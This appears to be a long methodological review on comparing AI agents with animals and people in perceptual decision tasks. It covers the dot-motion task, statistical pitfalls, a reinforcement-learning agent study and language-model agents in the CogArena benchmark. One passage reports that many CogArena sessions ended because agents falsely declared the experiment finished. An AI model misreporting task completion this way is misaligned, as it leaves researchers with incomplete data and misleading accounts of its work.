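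The fitted parameters help show how agent and animal differ. *The NMDA receptor antagonist ketamine impairs and delays context-dependent decision making* describes a convenient way to do this for a drug, which is to fit the drug and no-drug data together and give each parameter a baseline value plus a change caused by the drug. The same equations would work with "agent" in place of "drug". A change in k would mean that the agent is more or less sensitive to motion than the animal, and a change in A would mean that it is more or less cautious. A difference in non-decision time means little, because most agents have no nerves or muscles to cause such a delay.

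The number of trials needed depends on the parameter. According to *Cognitive Models in Intelligence Research*, simulations of the basic model show that 100 trials give fairly reliable estimates of the drift rate (the average slope of the evidence), and that more than 500 do not improve reliability further. Researchers can check their own design by simulating data with known parameters and testing whether the fit recovers them. Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues do this for two simple tasks in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026). They also check whether the procedure can identify which of several models produced a simulated dataset. If it can't, a good fit to real data is not evidence for one of those models over the others.

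A model with free parameters may fit the data only because it is flexible, so the researcher next tests whether it can predict data not used in the fit. The researcher can leave out one coherence level, fit the model to the rest, and predict accuracy and reaction time at the missing level. A harder test is to fit either the accuracy curve or the reaction-time curve and predict the other.

Kang, Petzschner and colleagues (2017), in *Piercing of Consciousness as a Threshold-Crossing Operation*, ran the harder test with five people. The participants watched moving dots for a period set by the computer, reported the direction, and then set a clock to the moment when they felt they had decided. The researchers fitted the diffusion model to these times alone, and the resulting parameters predicted the choices well for four of the five people.

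They also checked how easily such a success could arise by chance. None of 531,441 random combinations of parameters from different participants predicted the choices better. They then replaced the reported times with other curves that also rose with difficulty, ranging in shape from a squashed semicircle to a sharp spike. Even modest distortions of the real times made the predictions much worse. The same test works for an agent. If its reaction times don't predict its accuracy, the simplest accumulation model describes it poorly, even if both curves look smooth.

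### How strict the comparison is

Two subjects' curves can follow the same general trend and differ in everything else. The levels of agreement below are ordered from least to most strict.

| Level of agreement | What has to match | A difference it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Accuracy rises and reaction time falls as coherence rises | The agent slows down only on the very hardest trials |
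| Shape | How far each point lies between the curve's lowest and highest values | The agent's curve covers a tenth of the animals' range |
| Size | Thresholds in % coherence, slowing in milliseconds | The means agree, but the agent's errors are fast and the animals' are slow |
| Distribution | Quantiles for correct answers and errors, lapse rates, runs of errors | The agent makes its errors on different displays |
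| Single trials | The answer to each particular sequence of dots | A different internal process produces the same answers |

An agent and an animal can agree in direction simply because both do the task well. They are unlikely to agree on single trials by accident, because doing the task well doesn't determine which displays a subject gets wrong.

### Object recognition: agreement that disappears at a finer level

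The best demonstration that the level matters comes from object recognition. *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior of Humans* (Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues, 2018) compared people, monkeys and image-recognition networks on the same 2,400 images. Each image showed one of 24 objects, such as a camel or a wrench, at a random size, position and angle on an unrelated background. The subject saw the image for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it had contained. The researchers pooled 927,296 trials from 1,472 people and 836,117 from five monkeys.

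Each system's score was the correlation between its pattern of performance and that of the pooled humans, corrected for noise. Noisy data lower the raw correlation, so the correction divided it by the square root of the product of the system's reliability and the human pool's. Reliability is the correlation between the performance patterns from two random halves of the same system's or pool's trials. If a network's raw correlation with people is 0.45 and the reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, the corrected correlation is 0.45 / √(0.9 × 0.5), or 0.67. A perfect copy of the human pool should score about 1, however noisy the data.

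The coarsest pattern was how well each system recognised each of the 24 objects, and the next was how well it told apart each of the 276 pairs. For the finer patterns, the researchers used 240 of the images, for which they had many more trials, and subtracted each object's average. This left the differences in difficulty between images of the same object, such as a camel. The table compares the human pool with five other people, the monkeys and Inception-v3, the most human-like of the networks.

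| Pattern | Five other people | Five monkeys | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of each object | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Difficulty of each pair of objects | 0.94 | 0.77 | above 0.8 |
| Difficulty of each image | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Difficulty of each image against each wrong answer | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.53 |

On pairs of objects, the network resembled people slightly more than the monkeys did, but on individual images every network tested resembled people much less than the monkeys did. Researchers who compared only pairs of objects could have concluded that the network recognises objects as primates do. On individual images, Inception-v3 stayed below the monkeys even after the researchers gave it input sampled like a retina, trained it on images like those in the test, or pooled several copies trained from different random starting weights.

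Rajalingham and colleagues estimated how well a very large pool of monkeys would match people, and counted a network as primate-like if it matched people at least as well. This is more reasonable than requiring a score of 1, which even other people don't reach.

In the dot task, a single sequence of dots corresponds to a single image. At 6.4% coherence, some random sequences contain more rightward motion than others, and a psychometric curve averages over all of them. To compare single trials, the researcher has to save the dots the animal saw and show the same ones to the agent.

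Raw agreement is a misleading score for this comparison. If an animal and an agent are each right on 75% of trials, and their errors are unrelated, they will still agree on 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, of trials. The usual correction, called error consistency, is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

An observed agreement of 70% gives κ = 0.075/0.375 = 0.2. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove that, for two subjects of equal accuracy, κ can be interpreted as the fraction of answers one copies from the other while responding independently on the rest. An agent that copied a fifth of the animal's answers in this way would get a κ of 0.2.

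Unequal accuracies limit how high the score can be. If an agent is right on 95% of trials and an animal on 75%, they can agree on at most 80% of trials, so the highest possible κ is 0.27. The agent would then get a low score because it is more accurate than the animal. Klein and colleagues recommend testing at around 75% accuracy. In the dot task, the researcher can do this by comparing subjects at a coherence where their accuracies are similar.

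### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Five animals and one agent did the dot task at the same coherences and frame rate. The threshold is the coherence at which a subject is 82% correct, and slowing is the increase in mean reaction time from the easiest to the hardest trials. Unlike absolute reaction time, slowing doesn't depend on non-decision time.

| | Five animals | Mean | SD | Agent | Agent's distance from the mean |
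|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, % coherence | 6.8, 7.9, 8.4, 9.6, 11.3 | 8.8 | 1.7 | 8.1 | −0.4 SD |
| Slowing, ms | 310, 350, 390, 420, 480 | 390 | 65 | 45 | −5.3 SD |

The agent's threshold is well inside the between-animal range, but the amount it slows down on hard trials is far outside it. The agent would still pass a test that checked only whether it slows down, and its chronometric curve might have the right shape. A researcher who stretched the agent's time axis by a factor of 8.7 before comparing the curves would completely hide the mismatch in slowing.

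If the agent accumulates evidence at all, the accumulation model suggests a possible explanation. An agent with about a third of the animals' threshold distance (A) and three times their sensitivity (k) would have roughly these values, because accuracy depends on Ak and slowing depends mainly on A². The differences in A and k would then have cancelled out in the psychometric curve.

Five animals give only a rough estimate of the spread, so a cut-off of two standard deviations is too strict. If the measure is normally distributed, a sixth animal should fall within about 3.0 standard deviations of the mean 95% of the time. That range is 192 to 588 milliseconds for slowing, so the agent still fails. For the threshold, the range is 3.6 to 14.0% coherence, so an agent could be more than twice as sensitive as the average animal and still pass. The mismatch on timing is therefore much stronger evidence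 that the agent differs from the animals than the match on accuracy is that it resembles them.

The standard deviation also includes changes within each individual. In *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition*, people did a dot-motion task in repeated sessions, and lasting differences between them accounted for 56% of the variance in the decision threshold and 73% of that in the drift rate. The standard deviation from a single session would therefore overstate the lasting spread in thresholds by about a third. Averaging several sessions from each animal gives a fairer basis for comparison.

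### Sampling error

Accuracy measured over n trials has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true accuracy. When p is 75%, the standard error is 9.7 percentage points with 20 trials and 1.9 with 500.

Five identical animals tested on 20 trials each would appear to differ, with a standard deviation of nearly 10 percentage points. Their apparent range would include many agents that are nothing like them. Having too few trials therefore makes a match easier to get, and a researcher who wants one has no incentive to run more.

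Scores based on single trials are noisier still. Klein and colleagues found that, with 400 trials, the 95% confidence interval for κ was about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between humans and machines in an influential comparison. They recommend at least 1,000 trials. They also recalculated that comparison, which ranked 52 networks by their similarity to people, and confirmed its main result that people resembled each other more than any network resembled them. But every network's confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. In Brain-Score, a widely used benchmark that includes the same human data, any of the top ten networks by this measure could have been the second best.

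They calculated these intervals by bootstrapping. The computer draws trials at random from the real data, with replacement, until it has a new dataset of the original size, then repeats the analysis on it. The confidence interval is the middle 95% of the results from thousands of such datasets. The method works for almost any score, including thresholds and slowing.

### Failed trials in Chronocooked

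Agents sometimes fail to give any answer, and the rule for handling those trials can decide the result. *Chronocooked* (Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement-learning agents judge durations as people do. In one task, the agent puts an onion in an oven, which runs for either a short or a long time. The agent must then deliver the soup to one counter if the time was short and to another if it was long. After training, the researchers test the agent on durations in between and plot the share of "long" deliveries at each duration as a psychometric curve.

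Pednekar and colleagues exclude attempts in which the agent never delivers the soup from the curve, and drop a duration entirely if more than half of the attempts at it failed. They also report timing success only for training runs in which the agent learned to deliver soup. The table shows some of the results. LSTM and CTRNN are two kinds of recurrent network, and the number of units indicates how much memory they have.

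| Network | Runs that learned to deliver soup | Success at the timing task among those runs |
|---|---|---|
| No recurrent memory | 100% | 8.3% |
| LSTM, 125 units | 100% | 100% |
| CTRNN, 125 units | 85.4% | 75% |
| LSTM, 8 units | 22.2% | 100% |
| CTRNN, 8 units | 16.7% | 100% |

The CTRNN with eight units succeeded at the whole task in only 16.7% of its runs, while the one with 125 units succeeded in at least 64%. The last column excludes the failed runs, and there the networks with eight units do as well as any. Excluding failures is reasonable if the question is whether an agent that can cook can also judge time. Pednekar and colleagues report both columns and conclude that agents need enough memory to learn the task reliably, which the last column alone would not show.

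In the dot task, an agent usually runs out of time on weak motion, so excluding timed-out trials improves its results where it performs worst. Suppose it answers 60 of 100 trials at 3.2% coherence and gets 45 right. Its accuracy is 75% if the researcher excludes the other 40 trials and 65% if the researcher counts them as guesses. Excluding them also removes the agent's longest reaction times. Researchers should choose the rule before looking at the results, apply it to the animals' aborted trials as well, and report the number of failures at each coherence. If the two ways of counting lead to different conclusions, they should report both.

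### Other ways to get a false match

A good logistic fit shows only that responses change gradually from one choice to the other. *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (Hu, DuTell and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same logistic function to people and to eight image classifiers judging pictures that blended a duck with a rabbit. The fits were acceptable for both, but the classifiers were more inclined to call a picture a rabbit, and most of them switched between the two answers more sharply than people did.

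The slope of the classifiers' curves depended partly on how the researchers turned probabilities into answers. They drew each simulated answer at random according to the classifier's probability, which gave shallower curves than always taking the more probable label would have.

The agents in *Chronocooked* also produced curves shaped like human ones but with different parameters. For durations of 3 and 24 steps, the midpoint of the curve would be near 12 steps based on the pattern in human experiments. For the recurrent agents, it was about 10 or below. Pednekar and colleagues concluded that the agents resembled people qualitatively but not quantitatively.

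Researchers also sometimes treat a non-significant difference as a match. Suppose an animal's true accuracy is 75% and an agent's is 60%. With 20 trials each, a standard test would miss this difference about four times in five. One human regularity in *Chronocooked* is that the spread of responses stays a constant fraction of their mean as the target duration increases. Pednekar and colleagues counted an agent as consistent with it if they found no significant trend in that fraction. With only six target durations, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be significant, so the test could miss a substantial trend.

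To support a claim of equality, the researcher should choose the largest difference that would still count as a match, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that difference in either direction. In the worked example, the agent's threshold was 0.7 points below the animals' mean. Even if the agent's threshold were known exactly, the 95% interval for this difference would run from −2.8 to +1.4 points, because there are only five animals. That interval is too wide to show that the agent is within one standard deviation (1.7 points) of the species average. Showing this would take about 14 animals with the same mean and spread.

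If researchers tune an agent on the target data, for example by adjusting its discount rate until its threshold equals the monkeys', a match on that measure is uninformative. The slowing would still be a fair test if they had not tuned the agent to match that too.

Networks with the same design and training can behave differently because they started from different random weights, so a single training run is a sample of one. An agent like the eight-unit LSTM, which learned its task in 22% of runs, would have a 37% chance of failing in all four runs of a typical *Chronocooked* experiment. A researcher who trained it once and happened to succeed would get the impression that it learns reliably. Researchers should report the spread across runs alongside the spread across animals, but the two aren't equivalent. Rajalingham and colleagues, who used retrained networks as stand-ins for individual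 subjects, describe this as only one possible way to simulate individual differences.

Finally, any scoring procedure needs a chance floor, the score that random responding would get. If an agent gets one point for each of five signatures that has the right direction, and random responding produces either direction equally often, a random agent will average 2.5 points out of 5. It can do even better on some measures. For example, a random agent chooses the right-hand side half the time, so it would perfectly match an unbiased animal on side preference. The researcher can find the floor by running a random agent through the whole analysis, including the exclusion rules. A second agent that is as accurate as the animal but makes its errors independently gives a more demanding baseline, because it shows how much of the score comes from accuracy alone.

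## A reinforcement-learning agent on the dot-motion task

A recurrent network can learn to add up evidence without a built-in accumulator. Researchers have trained such networks on simplified forms of the dot-motion task for more than a decade. Wispinski and colleagues instead gave their network the moving dots themselves, then examined its choices, timing, internal activity, changes of mind and confidence.

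### Earlier networks

Song, Yang and Wang (2016), in *Training Excitatory-Inhibitory Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks*, replaced the dots with two noisy numbers, one for each choice. Their network had 100 units and had to raise the output for the larger number. They supplied the correct output on every trial but did not specify that the network should add anything up. They stopped training at about 85% correct on trials above zero coherence because they wanted smooth psychometric curves like those of monkeys, so the network's overall accuracy is not evidence that it resembles monkeys. They defined reaction time as how long an output took to reach a cut-off that they chose afterwards.

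Just before a response, the activity of an example unit in the network converged on a similar value for all coherences that favoured its choice, as in LIP. The cut-off applied only to the outputs, so nothing forced the internal units to converge. The researchers also trained three networks with different wiring rules on a version with a fixed viewing time. One had almost no restrictions, another had separate excitatory and inhibitory units as the cortex does, and the third also kept the pathways for the two inputs apart. Their performance did not differ, so the researchers could infer little about a network's wiring from its psychometric curve.

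A year later, the same researchers trained a network with rewards instead of correct answers. In *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks* (Song, Yang and Wang, 2017), the network chose every 10 milliseconds between holding its gaze, answering left and answering right. It earned one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error, and lost a point for answering too early. In the reaction-time version, the reaction time was the step on which the network chose a side, so measuring it required no cut-off.

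A second network learned to predict reward from the first one's activity. Its prediction was higher on easy trials, so it could be a measure of confidence. Song and colleagues also tested confidence through behaviour, with a wager that other researchers had used with monkeys. On half of the trials, a third option that always gave 0.7 points appeared after the stimulus ended. The first network chose this sure option more often when the evidence had been weak or brief. When it declined the sure option, it was more accurate than on trials without one, so its wagers depended on how each trial had gone as well as on the trial's difficulty.

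Quax and van Gerven (2018), in *Emergent mechanisms of evidence integration in recurrent neural networks*, gave their agent pictures instead of numbers. Each picture showed a handwritten digit under heavy visual noise, and the agent could name one of two digits or take another look, up to 50 times. It took more looks when the noise was heavier. Subtracting 0.005 or 0.01 points per look made it faster, and less accurate on the noisiest pictures. The activity of some units rose or fell at a rate that depended on the evidence, like that of neurons in LIP, while other units tracked the amount of noise regardless of the digit. The agent's errors were faster than its correct answers, as in the rats but not the monkeys.

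In a separate test with supervised training, the network benefited from extra looks only if the noise mask changed between them. People do take longer over pictures with an unchanging mask, and Quax and van Gerven suggest that they may be averaging out internal neural noise, which the network lacks.

None of these networks had to find motion in a video. In the conference poster *Integrating vision and decision-making models with end-to-end trainable recurrent neural networks*, Cheng, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) noted that researchers had historically studied visual perception and perceptual decisions separately. An agent that goes from pixels to a response has to both detect the motion and make the decision.

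### From pixels to a response

Wispinski and colleagues' agent has three main stages. The first applies 64 filters across the stack of four video frames. Each filter covers a 5-by-5-pixel patch in all four frames, so it can respond to a dot that has moved three pixels between the first frame and the fourth. The network then sums each filter's output over the whole image, which leaves 64 numbers describing the motion at that moment. The designers included this step because the task depends on overall motion, not on any one dot.

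These numbers go to 128 recurrent units, together with the agent's previous action, its previous reward and a signal that the task is on. The units are of the LSTM type, and each has a memory that it updates on every step:

new memory = f × old memory + i × new input

The network computes new values of f and i, each between 0 and 1, at every step. If both stay near 1, the memory is a running total. If f is 0.9, a sample loses half its influence in about seven steps, and if f is 0, the unit keeps nothing from earlier steps. The agent can therefore accumulate evidence, but whether it does depends on training.

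The final stage has two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor outputs the probabilities of answering left, answering right and waiting. The critic estimates the discounted reward still to come. Training raises the probability of actions that turn out better than the critic estimated and lowers the probability of those that turn out worse. Training used no animal data.

The agent earned one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error. The preprint's methods list the reward for a mistimed answer as +0.1, but this is probably a misprint. Wispinski's doctoral thesis, *Adaptive decision making in dynamic environments by artificial and biological agents* (2023), which includes an earlier account of the same work, gives it as −0.1 throughout. With either sign, waiting for the dots was the better policy, because even a pure guess while they were showing earned half a point on average.

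The researchers trained ten agents in each of three setups. In the first, agents chose left, right or wait, with one network pass per frame. The second offered the same choices with three passes per frame, and in the third, agents controlled a simulated arm. Within a setup, the agents differed only in their random starting conditions. The researchers then froze the networks and ran 500 test trials for each coherence and direction. Their rule was to reject any agent whose accuracy stayed below 80.3%, but all 30 passed. They chose the training settings through an informal search and don't report how many they tried.

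### Accuracy and response times

Agents with one pass per frame were right on 93.3% of trials on average. A logistic curve fit each agent's choices almost perfectly, with an average R² of 0.996. The agents responded faster at high coherence and failed to answer on only 0.35% of trials.

The agents' average accuracy of 93.3% can't include zero-coherence trials as often as the others. Half of those trials are wrong by chance, so the highest average possible across all seven coherences would be 92.9%, and the best agent reached 95.5%. If the average covers the six coherences above zero, the comparable figure for Roitman and Shadlen's monkeys is about 89%. This assumes the monkeys would have been perfect at 100% coherence, which they never saw. The agents were therefore at least as accurate as the monkeys.

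Wispinski and colleagues compared the agents' 93.3% accuracy with that of a hand-built model that was given an exact description of leftward and rightward motion. The model added up the motion over a fixed number of steps and then chose left or right. It was correct on 80.3% of trials with one step, 86.2% with two and 89.1% with three. They took 80.3% to be the highest accuracy possible with a single step, so they concluded that the agents must have used several steps per decision.

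But 80.3% is the limit only for a subject that must answer after one step, however informative that step is. Suppose the display is uninformative on four steps out of five, and on the fifth gives a signal that is right 95% of the time. A subject forced to answer after one step would be right on 59% of trials, while one that could wait for an informative step would be right on 95% without combining any steps. The agents could wait, so exceeding 80.3% doesn't show that they accumulated evidence. The study's control agents, described below, exceeded it without any memory.

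To test the speed-accuracy trade-off, the researchers trained four groups of 15 agents with discount rates of 0.96, 0.98, 0.99 and 1. Higher rates gave steeper psychometric curves and slower responses. The fitted line for mean response time rises by about 0.45 seconds from the lowest rate to the highest. At a rate of 0.96, a reward loses half its value in 0.28 seconds. Delay doesn't reduce a reward's value at a rate of 1, so those agents' timing partly reflects chance variation in training.

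This trade-off appears across agents, each with a setting fixed during training. No single agent had to change its own balance of speed and accuracy. The monkeys whose data the researchers plotted alongside the agents' did so when the rewards favoured one or the other, and Palmer and colleagues' observers did so when asked.

### Activity inside the network

Wispinski and colleagues regard the filter outputs as rough counterparts of neurons in MT, and the recurrent units as rough counterparts of those in LIP. Of the filter outputs, 75% had a sustained level of activity that depended on coherence, and 72.9% of the recurrent units showed what the researchers call accumulation dynamics.

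The second percentage is weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers measured how much each recurrent unit's activity changed from the onset of the dots to the first full step of motion, roughly the first 50 milliseconds. They counted the unit if this change varied significantly with coherence for either direction. A unit that merely passed on the latest evidence would also qualify, because its activity would change more when the motion was strong. With two tests per unit at the 5% level, about 10% of units unrelated to coherence would qualify by chance. The total also includes units that respond the same way to leftward and rightward motion. These may follow the strength of the motion, as some of Quax and van Gerven's units did, but they can't add up evidence for one direction against the other.

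The better evidence comes from the time course of individual units. In the researchers' example, activity keeps rising or falling through the trial, more steeply for stronger motion. When they lined up the trials by the moment of response, some units seemed to reach a common level that was lower on slower trials. This looks like a threshold that falls with time, as in Huang and Rao's reward-maximising model. The researchers describe the pattern but don't measure how many units followed it or how closely. Wispinski notes that at 100% coherence the agent seemed to decide from a single step of motion.

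### Stimulating single units

The thesis lists five requirements for primate-like decisions. The preprint omits one of them, that changing a unit's activity should change behaviour the way electrical stimulation does in monkeys. Wispinski describes such evidence as much stronger than a similarity in activity, and the thesis reports an experiment that provides some.

The accumulation model predicts that stimulating a unit that represents momentary evidence will act like extra motion in its preferred direction, while stimulating one that holds the running total will act like a head start toward one threshold. The table shows both effects at zero coherence for the model with the monkeys' approximate parameters (A = 0.7, k = 13.7). The two changes are sized to produce the same choices.

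| Change | Rightward choices | Mean decision time, rightward | Mean decision time, leftward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.49 s | 0.49 s |
| 5 percentage points of extra rightward coherence | 72% | 0.46 s | 0.46 s |
| Head start of 0.31 toward the right | 72% | 0.31 s | 0.60 s |

At this coherence, the two kinds of stimulation differ in their effects on decision times but not on choices. Extra motion leaves the two responses equally fast, while a head start for one response makes it faster and the other slower.

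Wispinski raised or lowered the activity of single units for as long as the dots were visible. Stimulating a unit made the agent choose that unit's preferred direction more often and sooner. Changing the activity of filter units roughly reproduced the pattern for extra motion, and changing that of recurrent units roughly reproduced the pattern for a head start. The plots show one left-preferring and one right-preferring unit from each layer of a single agent, although Wispinski states that the results extend to the other agents. The patterns again match only in shape, but the stimulation experiment connects the recurrent units to the agent's decisions, which the activity measurements alone can't do.

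### Changes of mind

Monkeys sometimes seem to favour one side early in a trial and then choose the other. Researchers detect these reversals by training a decoder, a statistical model that predicts the choice from the activity of many neurons, and tracking how its prediction changes during the trial. The reversals are more common when the motion is weak, and they correct mistakes more often than they cause them.

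Wispinski and colleagues trained a decoder on the recurrent units' activity at the moment of response, then applied it to earlier steps. They counted a change of mind if the decoder had strongly favoured the side the agent didn't end up choosing for at least four steps in a row, or 22 milliseconds. As in the monkeys, changes of mind were more frequent at low coherence, and significantly more were corrective than erroneous. The published analysis covers one representative agent.

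This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because any accumulator that performs above chance will produce it. On a rightward trial, a running total that first drops well below zero and then climbs to the upper threshold produces a corrective change. The mirror-image path, which climbs first and ends at the lower threshold, produces an erroneous one. By the argument used for the accuracy formula in the first section, the relative probability of the two paths depends only on where they end, and the first is exp(2AkC) times as likely as the second. Corrective changes should therefore outnumber erroneous ones by the same ratio as correct decisions outnumber errors, which is 3.4 to 1 at 6.4% coherence with the monkeys' approximate parameters.

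The exact ratio would be a more demanding test than its direction. Still, the decoding helps rule out the possibility that the agent had no preference until the last step, because it would then have had no earlier preference to reverse.

### The arm and the human volunteers

The third set of agents controlled the forces at the shoulder and elbow of a simulated arm and answered by touching one of two targets. The dots kept moving until the touch, so evidence continued to arrive during the reach. At each step, the agents also earned a tiny reward that was larger the further forward the hand was, which helped them learn.

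For comparison, 13 students did a similar task with their right arms. After ten practice trials, each completed 390 trials, 30 for each combination of coherence and direction. The researchers excluded an average of 15.6% of trials, for example because the response or the movement took too long. That left about 25 trials per combination, so if a student's true accuracy is 75%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of nearly nine percentage points.

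People and agents both made more curved movements on hard trials. Both sometimes switched targets in mid-reach, and did so more often when the motion was weak. People's switches corrected errors more often than they caused them (p = 0.00003). In the agents, this difference was marginal (p = 0.048 in a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction). A two-tailed test would give about 0.10. With ten agents, this is weak support for the one result that depends on visible changes of mind.

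People responded much more slowly than the agents. The graphs plot people's times on a scale that runs to six seconds and the agents' on one that runs to 0.6 seconds. Nerves and muscles slowed the people down, but the incentives also differed. The researchers asked people to be both quick and accurate, but they received course credit however they performed, while the agents lost reward with every step.

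After each trial, the students rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. The agents couldn't give a rating, so the researchers used the critic's estimate of the coming reward, taken just before the hand touched a target. Both were higher when the motion was stronger. The researchers describe the patterns as closely matched but give no statistic for the match.

Some agreement follows from how the critic is trained. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and an error earns 0, so an accurate estimate of the reward made just before the answer is close to the probability of being correct, which rises with coherence. The 2017 wager was a better test of confidence because the network had to act on its uncertainty. A useful check for these agents would be whether the critic's estimate is lower before errors than before correct answers at the same coherence.

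### Agents without memory and agents without noise

Wispinski and colleagues also trained two sets of nine agents with one thing changed.

| Agents | Training displays | Average accuracy | Activity before the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | All seven coherences | Well above 80.3% | Gradual build-up |
| No recurrence | All seven coherences | Well above 80.3% | Jump on the last step |
| No noise | 100% coherence only | About 80.3% | Build-up in two of nine agents |

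For the second row, the researchers replaced the recurrent units with ordinary units that keep no information from one step to the next. These agents learned the task faster than the standard agents. Their choices and response times depended on coherence in a similar way, and their filter units still represented the momentary motion. But in the example unit from the next layer, activity changed only on the step before the response. The researchers conclude that these agents used extrema detection, which means waiting for one strong sample.

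The study's most informative result for judging an agent by its behaviour is that two designs produced similar curves, even though one of them couldn't add up evidence beyond the four frames in its current input. The result is less surprising as proof that accumulation needs recurrence, which almost follows from the design because a network without memory can't keep a running total.

The agents in the last row learned from displays in which every dot moved the same way. They completed the task, but on noisy test displays their average accuracy didn't differ significantly from the one-step model's 80.3%. The researchers concluded from this result that environmental noise was critical. A single step was enough to determine the answer on every training trial, so these agents had no reason to learn to wait.

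Some details in the thesis weaken a strict version of this claim. Two of the nine agents developed activity resembling accumulation, though less clearly than the standard agents. Wispinski suggests that their motion filters were still poor early in training, which would have made the evidence noisy inside the network even though the display was clean. In another chapter, agents that foraged in a simulated three-dimensional world also developed accumulation-like activity without added noise. Noise seems to make accumulation more likely, but these cases suggest that it needn't come from the stimulus. The nine agents' low accuracy also has a simpler explanation, since they faced displays unlike any they had trained on, while the standard agents faced familiar ones.

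### The four claims

The claim of equal performance has reasonable support. All 30 agents learned the task, were accurate, and rarely failed to answer. The lowest and highest accuracies, 81.7% and 95.5%, came from agents trained to respond in different ways, so the range isn't comparable with the spread between animals doing one task.

The evidence shows that the agents and monkeys share behavioural signatures only in direction and general shape. Wispinski and colleagues show the agents' curves beside published curves from monkeys, but they didn't fit the two together, compare thresholds or test whether an agent falls within the range of variation between animals. The monkey curves for choices and response times come from one animal. The researchers acknowledge that the agents respond faster than animals and vary less in behaviour and internal activity, as expected without delays, internal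 noise or random actions during testing. The study doesn't show whether the agents slow down on hard trials by as many milliseconds as a monkey does, or whether their errors are slow like a monkey's.

The case that the agents accumulate evidence is fairly good, though the accuracy benchmark adds little to it. The case rests on the gradual build-up in the recurrent units, its absence in agents without memory, the early preferences that the decoder found, and the stimulation experiment in the thesis. The time courses and stimulation effects come from examples, so it is uncertain how consistently the agents accumulate evidence.

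The researchers looked only for a resemblance in procedure and left out features closer to the biology, such as the variability of neurons' firing. The agent has one stage that represents momentary motion and another that appears to add it up over time, as in the standard account of MT and LIP. But the designers chose a layer that sums motion across the image, followed by a layer with memory, so part of this arrangement was there before training. The standard account of LIP is also disputed.

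The study is more convincing on its own main question, which is why primates might accumulate evidence at all. Agents that started with random connections and learned only from reward seem to have learned to accumulate evidence when they had a memory and the displays were noisy. Wispinski notes that models with fewer than ten parameters can reproduce many of the same results, but a researcher has to build accumulation into those models. The researchers plan to release their code and data on publication, which would let others measure how much the agents slow down on hard trials and repeat the stimulation experiment on every agent.

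## Language-model agents in behavioural experiments

Wispinski and colleagues built a network for the dot task and trained it on nothing else. Researchers can also give a general-purpose language model an experiment as they would give it to a volunteer. The model's weights stay fixed during the experiment, so it has to do the task using its earlier training, the instructions and whatever its input still contains from previous trials.

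### Running a model as a participant

A language model only outputs text, so it needs a second program, called a scaffold, to operate a computer. At each step, the scaffold sends the model a screenshot of the web page and a list of its buttons and text boxes. The model writes its next actions, and the scaffold carries them out as clicks or keypresses. *Agent Skill*, the CogArena benchmark's instructions for participating agents, states that each task's instruction screen is the only briefing. It also gives two warnings that human volunteers rarely need: that agents must never reload the page, because doing so erases the data, and that a blank screen between trials is normal.

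Researchers have less control over a language-model agent than over a network they train themselves. Wispinski and colleagues could remove their agents' memory and retrain them. Most researchers can't retrain a commercial model or find out what data it was trained on.

Ten networks trained from different starting weights are ten agents, even if they are imperfect stand-ins for ten animals, but running one language model ten times is more like testing one animal in ten sessions. Results vary between these sessions because the stimuli differ and because the model's output is usually partly random, so their spread is not equivalent to the range between animals.

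The agent includes the scaffold and the prompt as well as the model. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which uses language models as stand-ins for people in social science experiments, assumes that one model can behave in qualitatively different ways under different agent specifications. In *CheeseBench*, one model's success rate ranged from 20% to 57% depending on settings such as how many past moves it could see and how many moves it made at a time.

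### Completion, accuracy and signatures in CogArena

*CogArena* runs ten experiments in a web browser. Besides the dot task, they cover learning from rewards, risky choices, repeated games, recall, picture recognition, phishing emails, foraging, combining elements to discover new ones, and moral dilemmas. The researchers tested each of four inexpensive models in ten sessions per experiment, for 400 sessions in total.

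Each session received three scores. The completion score is the share of five checks that the session passed, such as whether it reached the end of the experiment. The accuracy score is the share of people in earlier studies whom the agent would outperform if those people's results followed a normal distribution, so 0.5 means average. The signature score is a weighted average across behavioural signatures. A signature earns 1 if a statistical test finds it in the expected direction, 0.5 if the direction is right but the result isn't significant, and 0 otherwise. The average leaves out any signature that the session had too little data to test.

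Many sessions had too little data, and only 167 of the 400 passed all five completion checks. Of the other 233, 191 ended because the agent declared the experiment finished when it wasn't. The researchers called a session measurable if they could use its data to test at least half of the task's signatures by weight, and 276 sessions qualified.

In sessions where signatures could be measured, the agents' mean signature score was 0.490, compared with 0.184 for a program that pressed random keys. Scoring the other sessions as zero lowers the agents' mean across all 400 sessions to 0.365, which is still above the random program's score. But individual results were unstable. In 28 of the 40 combinations of model and task, the same model had a signature score of zero in some sessions and above zero in others.

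There are no human data yet on CogArena's own versions of the tasks. This matters more for accuracy, which depends on the size of an effect, than for signatures, which depend mainly on its direction.

### Capacities and biases

CogArena labels a signature a capacity if good performance also requires it, and a bias if it doesn't. Becoming more accurate as coherence rises, for example, is a capacity. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the opponent copies the agent's previous move, so cooperating after the opponent cooperates earns more and counts as a capacity. Retaliating after the opponent defects earns less than returning to cooperation at once, so tit-for-tat is a bias.

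In measurable sessions, the agents reproduced 31% of the capacities that could be tested and 66% of the biases. A shared bias can be evidence of a human-like process, because competence can't explain it. However, only six of the 39 signatures are biases, and four of those are preferences in moral dilemmas, such as saving more people rather than fewer. Those dilemmas accounted for 49 of the 67 biases that agents reproduced across all sessions with enough data. People often write about such preferences, so a model trained on human writing could reproduce them without deciding as people do. These preferences are therefore weak evidence that an agent shares the perceptual habits of a monkey or a mouse, such as favouring one side.

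### Dot motion from a screenshot

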